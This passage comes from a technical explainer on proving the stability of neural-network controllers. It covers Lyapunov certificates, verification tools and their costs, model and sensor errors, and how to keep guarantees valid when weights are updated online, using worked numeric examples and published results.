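which is negative for every $x$ from 1.25 up to, but not including, 5. So $V$ falls from every nonzero start with $|x| < 5$, and the state can't leave that interval because its distance from zero keeps shrinking. A start at 4 leads to 3.8, 3.56, 3.27 and so on, dropping below 1 on the eighth step. At exactly 5 the saturated controller can only hold the state where it is, since $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$. A start at 6 leads to 6.2, 6.44, 6.73 and then away for good.

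The region of attraction is therefore exactly the interval between −5 and 5, and the limit on the command alone determines its size. When $|x|$ is close to 5, each step barely reduces $V$, so a proof with a fixed $\kappa$ covers a smaller interval. The proof reaches $|x| = 4.88$ with $\kappa = 0.01$ but only 3.98 with $\kappa = 0.1$, so guaranteeing a faster return shrinks the interval it covers.

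### Searching for a controller and a Lyapunov function

If the system has one state variable, the square of that variable is an obvious candidate for $V$. For a drone with a network as its controller, a good $V$ is hard to guess, so researchers usually make $V$ a second network, or a quadratic with adjustable coefficients, and train it together with the controller. They call a $V$ that passes the check a certificate, meaning a mathematical proof about a model, not an authority's approval.

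Some of the conditions can hold by design. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build one version of $V$ from a network $\phi$ and an adjustable matrix $R$. With the equilibrium at zero, it is

$$V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(0)| + \lVert(\epsilon I + R^{T}R)\,x\rVert_1$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars add up the absolute values of the entries. Whatever the weights are, this is zero at $x = 0$ and positive elsewhere. They also subtract the controller network's output at the equilibrium from its output everywhere else, so that the loop rests where it should. That leaves two things to train for and verify: $V$ has to fall, and the state has to stay inside the region.

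Training then alternates with a search for failures. One program proposes a controller and a $V$. A second program searches a chosen box of states for one where the condition fails. If it finds one, the first program adds that state to its training data, adjusts the weights to remove the failure, and proposes again. This is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Suppose the first controller proposed for the example plant is $u = -0.1x$. The next state is $1.1x$, so $V = x^2$ rises, and the search might return $x = 1$, where $V$ goes from 1 to 1.21. Retraining strengthens the controller, perhaps to the saturated $-0.8x$ of the example, and the failures near zero disappear. But if the box runs from −6 to 6, the search can now return $x = 5.5$, where the next state is 5.6. Retraining cannot remove this counterexample, because even the largest permitted command is too weak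 to move the state closer to zero.

Older methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box, and afterwards took the largest set of the form $V(x) \le c$ that fitted inside. No choice of $V$ satisfies that requirement for the example controller on a box that includes 5, since the state there doesn't move and $V$ can't fall. Yang and colleagues changed the requirement. For every $x$ in the box, they ask that

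$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\ \text{is in the box}\,\big]$$

The proved region is the part of the box where $V$ is below the threshold $\rho$, and what happens in the rest of the box no longer matters. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\rho = 23$, the example now passes on the box from −6 to 6, which proves convergence from every starting point with $|x|$ below about 4.8.

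The change also lets the region fill the box's corners. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a two-dimensional state shrinks by 10 percent at every step and $V$ is the squared distance from the centre. On a square with sides of length 2, the older method proves convergence only inside a circle of area 3.14, while the new one covers the whole square, with an area of 4. For their six-state drone, a quick search kept finding counterexamples during training under the older requirement, so they never had a candidate to verify.

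### Three methods and their results

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues trained a network controller and a network $V$ together and proved the result. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They also replaced the plant's equations with a network that approximates them. All three networks use a variant of ReLU, so the Lyapunov condition is piecewise linear. Representing each neuron's on/off state as a variable that is either 0 or 1 turns the search for violations into a mixed-integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A solver finds the plant state in the box with the largest violation, and if that violation is zero, the proof is complete.

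This is exact but slow. For a pendulum with two state variables (angle and rate of turn), training and proof took a few minutes on a small box and up to three hours on a large one. On the large box, they took a day for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables, and three days for a drone that moves in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. As with other exact verifiers, the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

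Dai and colleagues also compared adding the counterexamples to a training set with adjusting the weights directly to reduce the single worst violation. For the pendulum, the training-set method took 8.4 seconds and direct adjustment took 224. On the 12-state drone, the training-set method ran out of time after five days, while direct adjustment averaged 65.7 hours, though over only three runs and on a fairly small box. They guess that a limited set of bad states covers two dimensions well but 12 badly, which seems plausible.

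Yang and colleagues use the plant's own equations instead of an approximation. During training, they look for violations of the Lyapunov conditions by gradient ascent, which takes little compute but can miss counterexamples. They run α,β-CROWN only after training, repeating it with different values of $\rho$ to find the largest one it can verify.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CT-BaB, a method that trains on small boxes of states instead of single states. For each box, it computes a guaranteed upper limit on the violation, using the same kind of linear bounds as the verifier, and adjusts the weights to push that limit below zero. It splits the boxes that still fail. After training, the verifier starts from these boxes instead of from scratch. The training also needs a term that rewards a large region,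 because a $V$ that exceeds $\rho$ almost everywhere would satisfy the condition but prove stability for almost no states.

Shi and colleagues report these verification times and region sizes for the two methods:

| Plant | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time | Region | CT-BaB: time | Region | CT-BaB region as share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 | 88% |
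| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 | 52% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | – | 2.7 s | 1.35 | 8% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 | 1% |
| The same drone with a lidar sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

The regions are measured by volume in a space that mixes positions, angles and speeds, so their sizes can be compared only within a row. The last column comes from dividing each volume by the box's volume. The times exclude training, which took between two minutes and two hours for CT-BaB.

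CT-BaB does better on every plant where a comparison exists. For the drone with lidar, its region is 164 times larger by volume, which in eight dimensions means only about 1.9 times wider in each direction. The region still fills only a thousandth of the box, partly because of geometry. A ball that just fits inside a cube fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 8 percent in six and 1.6 percent in eight. The rest probably reflects limits on what the controller can do and what the verifier can prove, but the figures don't separate the two.

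The verifier's workload rises even faster than the times do. After training, α,β-CROWN had to examine 12 pieces of the box for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the six-state drone and 2.7 billion for the drone with lidar. When it started from scratch on the drone with lidar, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

Proofs for continuous time are even harder. They must show that $V$'s rate of change is negative. Computing that rate means multiplying the slopes of $V$ by the plant's motion, and such products are difficult to bound tightly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers with much larger regions than either method in the table. For a pole on a cart, the region was about 330 times larger than CT-BaB's. Their proofs took about 4 seconds for two-state plants but 21 hours for the cart.

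For the six-state drone, 58 hours of computing proved only that the state never leaves a certain set, not that it converges to hovering. That weaker claim required checking only a thin shell at the set's edge. For a 12-state drone, over a million simulated trajectories all converged, but a longer search found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. The simulations are decent evidence that the controller works, but they don't prove it, and this $V$ proves nothing about the drone because it fails the condition at those states.

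*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a way to enlarge the proved region without retraining the networks, and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. A rigid aircraft that moves freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, not counting any for its actuators or sensor errors. The loop around the F-15's fixed network would therefore probably be much harder to verify than the network itself.

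Every method has trouble near the equilibrium, regardless of size. Both $V$ and its change approach zero there, so a bound that is even slightly loose can't show that $V$ falls. Yang and colleagues made the verifier split the box more often near the equilibrium. The continuous-time proofs leave out a small neighbourhood around it, so they guarantee that the state reaches the neighbourhood, but not the equilibrium itself.

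Mistakes in the checking software are a risk here too. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier published result for a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft had skipped parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier method no longer worked on that model.

### If the plant model is wrong

All these proofs are about $g$, which includes a model of the plant. Suppose the true coefficient in the example is 1.3 instead of 1.2. The saturated controller then pulls the state back only if $1.3x - 1 < x$, so the region of attraction ends at 3.33 instead of 5. From a start at 4, which the proof covers, the state now moves to 4.2, 4.46, 4.80 and keeps growing. An 8 percent error in one coefficient removes a third of the region, and rerunning the verifier on the old model would not reveal the error.

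Dai and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Their network model of the 12-state drone was less accurate than their other models, because a better one would have been too large for the solver. $V$ always fell along trajectories of the network model, but it sometimes rose when they simulated the same controller with the drone's physical equations. The simulated drone still reached its hovering position every time, but the proof did not guarantee that it would. The verification contest's Lyapunov benchmark has the same limitation. Ladner and colleagues describe its plant as a small ReLU network trained to approximate a drone, so solving a case proves a result only about that network.

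One remedy is to prove the condition for a whole family of plants. If the coefficient could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, $V = x^2$ falls for every plant in that range as long as $|x|$ is below 3.33. The proof then holds for the true plant even if its exact coefficient is unknown, but the guaranteed region is only as large as the worst plant in the family allows.

Disturbances such as gusts need a similar allowance. If every step of the original example includes a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, the region shrinks to $|x| < 4.5$, and the state settles within about 0.17 of zero instead of reaching it. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a general version. If disturbances add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step and the controller removes at least a fraction $\kappa$ of $V$, the state can't leave the region where $V \le \rho$ as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$, because at the edge the controller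 removes at least as much as the disturbance adds.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, trained functions meant to tolerate model errors. (A barrier function is related to $V$ and shows that the state never enters an unsafe region.) Yang and colleagues class this work with methods that rely on sampled states and don't yet give formal guarantees. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, aim to provide those guarantees. They point out that existing certificates for controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) hold only for an ideal, unperturbed plant, and they construct certificates that remain valid when the plant deviates from that ideal.

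Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, also train controllers against worst-case disturbances and model errors, then verify them with α,β-CROWN. Their proved regions were up to 78 times larger than those of a more traditional method. They derived that method themselves, so the factor may partly reflect how conservative the method is.

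Another option is to estimate the plant's equations from recorded data, as Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) do in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They then train a controller and a $V$ for the estimated plant. They verify most of the region with a solver and use a linear approximation around the equilibrium. The proof also holds for the real plant, assuming that the engineers start with a list of mathematical terms that includes every term in the true equations (extra terms do no harm) and that the data are varied enough to determine all the coefficients.

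The second assumption can fail in ordinary operation. Suppose the plant is $x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k$ with $a$ and $b$ unknown, and every recording comes from runs with the controller switched on and unsaturated, so that $u_k = -0.8x_k$. The data then determine only that $a - 0.8b = 0.4$. The true values, $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, satisfy this equation, but so do $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, for which the region of attraction would end at 2 instead of 5. Telling the two apart requires data with inputs that differ from the controller's. Hu and colleagues also derive a version for imperfect data, which requires $V$ to fall for every plant consistent with the measurements.

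### If the sensors are wrong

Most of these results assume that the controller receives the exact state. In the example, a sensor that reads 0.5 too high makes the loop settle at −0.67, where the controller's slightly wrong command balances the plant's drift. The proof for perfect sensing is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the loop with this sensor error.

Yang and colleagues went further than earlier work by proving stability for controllers that have access to only part of the state. One balances a pendulum from its angle alone. The other keeps a drone at a constant height using six lidar beams with a range of 5 metres. In both cases, an additional network, called an observer, estimates the full state from the measurements. The proof must cover both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum. This doubling is a large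 part of why verifying the drone with lidar takes so much computation.

Even here, only the initial state and its estimate are uncertain. The sensor readings have no noise, and the observer contains a perfect copy of the plant's equations. A proof for a real lidar would also have to allow for measurement error, which would probably shrink a region that is already small.

### When no Lyapunov function turns up

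A failed search is weak evidence of instability. Consider a plant with two state variables that follow the rule

$$(x_1,\ x_2) \;\to\; (2x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$$

A control loop that maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, 0.1x_1)$ at each step is stable, because two steps multiply both variables by 0.2 and so every starting point converges to zero. But with $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises $V$ from 1 to 4. A verifier would correctly reject this $V$ and return (0, 1) as a counterexample, even though the system is stable. Choosing $V = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ instead proves stability, because its value after one step is $0.1x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, which is smaller everywhere except at the origin.

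By the converse Lyapunov theorem, every asymptotically stable loop has a Lyapunov function. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to construct one, and the form an engineer has chosen for $V$ may not include any. If a verifier runs out of time, we can't conclude from that whether the loop is stable.

Dai and colleagues found that their controllers often worked outside the region they had verified. They simulated the six-state drone from 10,000 random starts in a box slightly larger than the verified one, and it reached its target from 9,996 of them. With a standard linear controller, it did so from 8,078. The pendulum also converged from many starts outside its verified region.

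*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the condition on $V$, allowing it to rise for a few steps if a weighted combination of its next several values is low enough. In the two-variable example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ was rejected, but it would pass this relaxed condition because 0.2 times its next value plus 0.8 times the value after that is always below its present value.

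Allowing $V$ to rise temporarily suits reinforcement learning, because training already produces a value function, an estimate of future reward that tends to improve as the system approaches its goal. The method adds a trained correction to the value function and also learns the weights. However, if $V$ can rise, the state can leave the set where $V \le \rho$ before it returns, so the engineer also has to make sure that the system stays safe in the meantime.

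*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* reports that certificates for complex systems are hard to learn and even harder to verify. Dividing the task can also help, and the paper describes a sequence of simpler certificates that together prove that a controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states.

AI systems can now propose $V$ as a readable formula. Fu, Li and You (2026) note in *SLyM* that no general procedure constructs Lyapunov functions for all systems. They use a large language model to suggest the form of $V$ and a conventional optimisation program to find the coefficients, because language models are poorly suited to producing exact numbers. For the two-variable plant, a model might suggest $px_1^2 + qx_2^2$, and the program would then find that any positive $p$ works with a $q$ between $4p$ and $100p$. SLyM outperformed the neural, algebraic and generative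 methods it was compared with on all its benchmarks.

*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) argues that earlier methods using transformers or reinforcement learning search only locally, so they may miss a formula that exists. Its method systematically searches a defined space of formulas, using sampled trajectories as data. If a systematic search finds nothing, it can rule out the formulas in that space, but $V$ could still have a form outside it.

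The proof doesn't depend on where a formula came from. A language model can suggest a hundred bad candidates and waste only time, as long as a sound program checks the one the engineers use. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to write certificates and a logic solver or the proof checker Lean to verify them. A short formula also has an advantage over a network as $V$, because an engineer can check a formula like $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ by hand.

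## What changes in the proof when the weights keep changing

Once an online learner makes its first update, a stability proof for its original weights is still true but no longer applies to the running loop, which uses the new weights.

### The weights become part of the state

One step of a learning loop has two parts:

$$x_{k+1} = F_{W_k}(x_k), \qquad W_{k+1} = W_k + K e_k$$

Here $F_W$ is the closed loop with the network's weights set to $W$, and the second equation is the general update rule, with learning gain $K$ and learning error $e_k$. The next step depends on the current weights as well as the plant's state, so the weights are now state variables too.

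Treating the weights as state variables makes the system much larger. A network with six inputs, ten hidden neurons and two outputs has 92 weights, counting biases. If it controlled the six-state drone, the combined system would have 98 state variables, while the largest system in the proofs described so far had 12.

The learning error also depends on things outside the loop, such as the pilot's commands, gusts and sensor noise. The proof therefore has to hold for every stream of data that the learner might meet. To see what a bad stream can do, replace the weight 0.8 in the small example network with a learned gain $g$:

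$$u = 1 - \text{ReLU}(gx + 1) + \text{ReLU}(gx - 1)$$

The plant is still $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$. Suppose errors from a faulty sensor push $g$ steadily down. At $g = 0.1$ the state grows by 10 percent per step, and once it passes 5, even the largest command can't bring it back. If the errors push $g$ up to 2.3 instead, the state ends up changing sign at every step, and its distance from zero stays between about 0.43 and 0.48.

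*Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications* (Knight, 2008) describes two approaches to this problem. Most researchers take one learning algorithm and prove it stable for some class of plants, often by deriving the learning law from a Lyapunov function. Others accept any learning algorithm but restrict the updates it can make. Restricting updates is more general, but it requires monitoring the weights during operation, which can add considerable computation.

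### Why checking each setting is not enough

Freezing the weights after each update and testing the frozen loop does not prove that the learner is safe, even if every setting it visits is stable. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, warns against restricting the updates this way, and a small example shows why.

Take a plant with two state variables, each of which halves at every step if left alone. A linear network adds a command to each variable. In one setting, its only nonzero weight is a 2 that feeds $x_2$ into $x_1$. In the other, the 2 feeds $x_1$ into $x_2$. The two closed loops are

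$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A linear loop converges to zero from every start if all its eigenvalues have absolute value less than 1. Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, and so are both eigenvalues of $B$, so each setting is stable if it stays fixed. Starting from (0, 1), $A$ alone gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13), (1, 0.06) and then converges to zero.

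If the learner alternates between $A$ and $B$, starting with $A$, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1), (4.5, 19.1), (40.4, 9.5) and (20.2, 85.5). In the long run, every two steps multiply the state by about 4.49, the larger eigenvalue of the product $BA$. Under $A$ alone, $x_2$ increases $x_1$ but $x_1$ has no effect on $x_2$, so the increase dies out. When the matrices alternate, $B$ feeds $x_1$ back into $x_2$, and each variable amplifies the other.

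Each setting has its own valid Lyapunov function. $V_A = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ falls at every step under $A$, and $V_B = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ falls at every step under $B$. On the first step above, which uses $A$, $V_A$ falls from 10 to 6.5. On the second, which uses $B$, $V_B$ falls from 40.25 to 28.1, but $V_A$ rises from 6.5 to 181.6. Each proof is correct for steps taken under its own setting but doesn't cover steps taken under the other.

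Moving gradually between the stable settings $A$ and $B$ doesn't prevent instability, because some settings between them are unstable even when the weights are frozen. At the halfway point, both cross-weights are 1 and the loop has an eigenvalue of 1.5.

If a single $V$ falls whenever the loop uses $A$ and whenever it uses $B$, it falls for every sequence of the two, which rules out this kind of growth. No such $V$ exists for these matrices, since the alternating state grows without limit. If the cross-weight were 0.7 instead of 2, $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ would fall under both settings, so the learner could switch between them at any time. With a cross-weight of 0.8, alternating makes the state grow by about 8 percent every two steps.

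### One Lyapunov function for a whole range of weights

With $S$ again standing for the states that the proof covers, the condition for a set of permitted weights $\Omega$ is almost the same as for a fixed network:

$$V(F_W(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F_W(x) \in S, \qquad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } W \in \Omega$$

$V$ falls at each step for any permitted weights, so the proof doesn't depend on the learning rule. As long as the learner keeps the weights in $\Omega$, the state converges, whether the learner is slow, fast, badly tuned or fed false data. Control engineers call such a $V$ a common Lyapunov function.

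The example network has one, $V = x^2$. While the network is unsaturated, the next state is $(1.2 - g)x$, which is closer to zero than $x$ whenever $g$ is between 0.2 and 2.2. Let $\Omega$ be the slightly narrower range from 0.3 to 2.1, so that each unsaturated step shrinks the distance to zero by at least 10 percent. When the network is saturated, $V$ falls if $|x|$ is between 0.455 and 5, by the earlier calculation. With $g$ at most 2.1, the network saturates only when $|x|$ is above 0.476, so $V$ falls for every $g$ in $\Omega$ and every nonzero start with $|x| < 5$. For $|x|$ up to 3.33, each step removes at least 19 percent of $V$.

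A few lines of code can enforce the limit by resetting $g$ to 0.3 whenever an update takes it lower, and to 2.1 whenever one takes it higher. This is a simple case of projection, which moves an updated value to the nearest permitted point.

The margin inside the exact limits is necessary. Suppose the learner could use any $g$ above 0.2, starts at $g = 0.3$, and halves its distance from 0.2 at every update. Every setting it uses is stable, and $V$ decreases at every step, but the decreases shrink so quickly that a state starting at 1 settles near 0.81 instead of returning to zero. The fixed $\kappa$ in the condition excludes this case.

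The guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner performs well. With $g = 1.2$ the loop removes all of any small deviation in one step, and with $g = 0.3$ it removes only a tenth. The proof allows both values, so it would still hold if the learner moved from the better one to the worse one.

Uncertainty about the plant shrinks the permitted set as well as the region. If the plant's coefficient could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, then $g = 0.3$ no longer works, because the state stays where it is when the coefficient is 1.3. To restore the 10 percent margin, $g$ must stay between 0.4 and 2.0.

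### Kretchmar's static and dynamic tests

Nobody can work out the permitted set by hand for a network with many weights. Kretchmar gave a method for computing one and described it as the first to guarantee stability while a neural controller is still training. The network adds a correction to the command of the existing controller, a conventional linear one that keeps the plant stable by itself, so the operators can switch the network off if it fails.

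The static test covers fixed weights. Its difficulty is the network's curved functions, because the standard tools of robust control (the design of controllers that tolerate errors in the plant model) need a linear system plus some bounded uncertainty. The network uses the hyperbolic tangent, whose output is always between 0 and 1 times its input. Kretchmar therefore replaced each hidden neuron with a multiplier of the form

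$$0.5 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1$$

where $\delta$ is unknown. If the linear system is stable for every possible $\delta$, it is stable for the real neuron too, because the real neuron always behaves like one of the allowed multipliers.

The dynamic test adds a second kind of uncertainty, in the weights. Each weight $w_i$ may vary over time anywhere between $w_i(1-p_i)$ and $w_i(1+p_i)$. These ranges form a box in weight space around the current weights. The program resizes the box until it finds, to within about 5 percent, the largest one that passes the test.

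Learning then proceeds in rounds. The learner trains freely until an update would take some weight out of the box. The program rejects that update, computes a new box around the current weights, and resumes training. The new box may extend past the edge of the old one, so each edge is only a temporary limit. But as the weights approach a setting that is actually unstable, the boxes shrink towards zero size and learning stops.

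Kretchmar first tried this on a simple positioning task, with three hidden neurons and a deliberately weak linear controller. Over a ten-second simulation, adding the trained network cut the sum of squared tracking errors from 33.2 to 11.7. The result shows that learning can work inside the boxes, but the task didn't require a network, because a better-chosen linear controller would have been optimal. In a version with a single hidden neuron, training took five rounds.

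The strength of the guarantee depends on which of Kretchmar's two robust-control tools was used. The commercial tool, for μ-analysis, assumed that the uncertain parts of the system were linear and didn't change over time, which is false for a learning network. Kretchmar acknowledges in the dissertation that an unstable system could pass this test, and treats passing only as a good indicator of stability. The other tool, based on integral quadratic constraints (inequalities that limit how a component's output can relate to its input), can prove stability, provided the weights change no faster than a stated rate. However, it was an unsupported test version and ran more slowly.

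The theorem covers weights that move inside one box, but not the change to a new box between rounds. Each new box needs its own proof, and an endless series of boxes, each with a different Lyapunov function, could in principle fail in the same way as $A$ and $B$. If training stops after a few rounds, the last box's proof applies from then on, although the state may have grown when the boxes changed. A common $V$ for all the boxes would cover these changes too, but the method doesn't search for one.

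The test is conservative, meaning that it rejects some settings that are in fact safe. It treats the neurons' multipliers as independent, although they all depend on the same inputs, and it lets every weight vary in the worst possible combination. A more conservative test produces smaller boxes, so the program has to compute new ones more often. Knight gives this as a reason the early methods needed so much computation. As a remedy, Knight changes the learning rule slightly, adding a push away from the edge of the provably stable region so that the learner reaches it less often.

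Another approach limits the network's behaviour instead of its individual weights. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) also add a network to a linear controller. They compute a maximum Lipschitz bound for the network, which limits how much its output can change per unit change in input. Every network within the bound stabilises the plant from the same set of starting states, even as the plant's parameters vary within known limits. A larger bound allows more networks but may shrink the set of safe starting states, so they choose the two together. Some earlier work solved an optimisation problem at every weight update, which their training method avoids.

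To apply such a limit to the example plant, suppose a linear controller supplies $-0.8x$ with no saturation, so that the loop without the network is $x_{k+1} = 0.4x_k$. If the network adds $-hx$, the next state is $(0.4 - h)x$, and the loop is stable for any $h$ between −0.6 and 1.4. A Lipschitz bound limits only the size of $h$, not its sign, so it must keep $|h|$ below 0.6 to guarantee stability. This excludes $h = 1$, even though the loop is stable at that value.

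Talukder and Kumar's guarantee covers any single controller within the bound. To switch among controllers during operation, a learner needs one $V$ that works for all of them. A shared set of safe starts is not enough, since $A$ and $B$ both have the whole plane as their region of attraction and alternating between them still fails. In the one-variable example, $V = x^2$ works for every $h$ up to the bound, so the learner can change $h$ arbitrarily often.

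### Frozen versions with periodic updates

A simpler compromise is to occasionally replace a fixed network with a retrained one that has its own proof. Doing this while the aircraft is on the ground raises no new problem.

Switching versions during operation is riskier because the plant may be in a state that the new proof doesn't cover. Suppose a retrained version of the example network never commands more than 0.7, so its region of attraction ends at 3.5 instead of 5. The old version would have recovered from $x = 4$, but if the switch happens there, the state goes to 4.1, 4.22, 4.36 and keeps growing. A safe switch has to wait until the state is inside the new version's proven region.

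The time between changes matters too. This is what happens if the system holds $A$ for several steps, then $B$ for equally many, and repeats the cycle:

| Steps in each setting | Long-run change in the state per full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.49 |
| 2 | × 4.12 |
| 3 | × 2.28 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
| 5 | × 0.39 |

If each setting is held for at least five steps, the state converges, even if the holds differ in length, because each setting then lasts long enough to undo the growth it causes at first. Control engineers call this minimum hold the dwell time. It can allow changes when no common $V$ exists, but the engineers need to know how large the temporary growth can be for every version they might install.

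They also need time for the proofs. The verification times given earlier, from seconds to hours, are short enough for a monthly update, but no verifier of this kind could check every update of a learner that changed its weights several times a second.

Engineers can avoid some of this work by reusing the old proof, which is usually called incremental re-verification. The easiest way is to use the slack in the old result. The original example network has outputs between −1 and 1, and the requirement was −1.5 to 1.5, which leaves a slack of 0.5 on each side. Suppose retraining changes each hidden neuron's weight and bias by at most 0.04. For $|x|$ up to 5, each neuron's input changes by at most $5 \times 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24$, so the two neurons together change the output by at most 0.48. This is less than 0.5, so the requirement still holds and engineers don't need to run the verifier again.

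If the slack is too small, the verifier can still start from the old proof's division into cases. CT-BaB saved time on the drone with lidar by starting the verifier from the boxes that training had produced. This suggests that reusing the old cases could help a lot, although CT-BaB's result was for a first proof, not one after an update. Knight tested a related idea on small recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs. Successive stability checks are similar optimisation problems, so the solver can begin each one from the previous solution. The examples included weight matrices of 5 by 5 and 10 by 10.

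### Regions of weight space that preserve a property

The slack calculation defines a region of weight space. Every network whose hidden weights and biases are within 0.04 of the original satisfies the requirement, regardless of the data or algorithm that produced it. Recent methods compute such regions automatically and make them as large as possible.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this for properties such as "accuracy on the earlier task stays above 90 percent". It uses interval bounds like those in the previous examples, but with an interval for each weight instead of each input. Computing the bounds once takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimisation program widens the intervals while keeping the guaranteed accuracy above the limit, and a final calculation checks the result. Any training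 method can then be used to update the network, and the software moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end. If the network learns several tasks in turn, each weight has to stay where its intervals for all the tasks overlap.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network with two small convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and one ordinary layer. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet, an earlier method with the same aim, took 70.

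The experiments also included much larger models, but let only a small part of each one change. The experiment on colour photographs retrained only the classifier at the end of an 18-layer network. The one on hate-speech detection froze language models from OpenAI and others and updated a single linear layer on top. The bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, so the early layers of a deep network can barely change. In principle the method can handle a model of any size, but it can usefully let only a much smaller number of weights change.

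The accuracy guarantee is also statistical, because the engineers have only a sample of the task's data. For 95 percent confidence, a standard formula subtracts about 3.9 percentage points from the accuracy measured on 1,000 independent test examples, or about 1.2 points with 10,000. The formula assumes that future data for the old task come from the same source as the sample. If the data drift, the guarantee no longer applies.

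*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an accident on the next step. The method then finds a box of weights within which the controller's preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. It checks this using the probabilities that the network assigns to the actions. For example, if a state has three safe actions whose probabilities add up to more than 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4 and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe.

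They tested this in a small game called Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They trained a controller on one layout, retrained it on another, and then tried it again on the first. These are averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid:

| Retraining method | Safe choices in dangerous states, old layout | Crossings without a fall, old layout | Goal reached, old layout | Goal reached, new layout |
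|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The penalty method, a common defence against forgetting, only discourages harmful changes. SafeAdapt forbids them, and on this grid doing so did not reduce its performance on the new layout. On an 8-by-8 grid, its performance on the new layout dropped slightly.

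SafeAdapt's guarantee also holds under continual updates, unlike a set of separate stability proofs. No permitted weights choose an unsafe action in any state, so the guarantee applies to each step separately, and the weights can change between steps as long as they remain permitted. But the method needs a finite list of states, whereas an aircraft's speed and attitude vary continuously. The guarantee also covers only the old layout, so the controller could still fall into the new layout's holes while learning it.

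Researchers have applied the same principle to other properties. *SHIELD* (2025) gives a condition on weight updates under which an image classifier keeps its proven resistance to small input changes on earlier tasks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) concerns language models, whose benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one exact set of weights in a released file. It identifies the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning in service. Its method lets a model learn without changing the released file, and it proves that training keeps the weights within a permitted set. However, learning changes the model's answers, so an unchanged file doesn't by itself show that the old test results still apply.

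None of these four methods proves that a control loop is stable. The same kind of calculation could in principle prove stability by checking the condition on $V$ over a box of states and a box of weights together. But verifiers already had to examine billions of pieces for an eight-state drone with fixed weights, and intervals on the weights would make every bound looser.

It is harder to choose a region that leaves room for what the network will need to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest regions were often not the most useful, because the optimisation tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output. In one experiment with digits, a network confined to a region computed by the basic method reached 20 percent accuracy on its second task. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39 percent. Using a small sample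 of data from the second task to choose which weights to free raised it to 73 percent.

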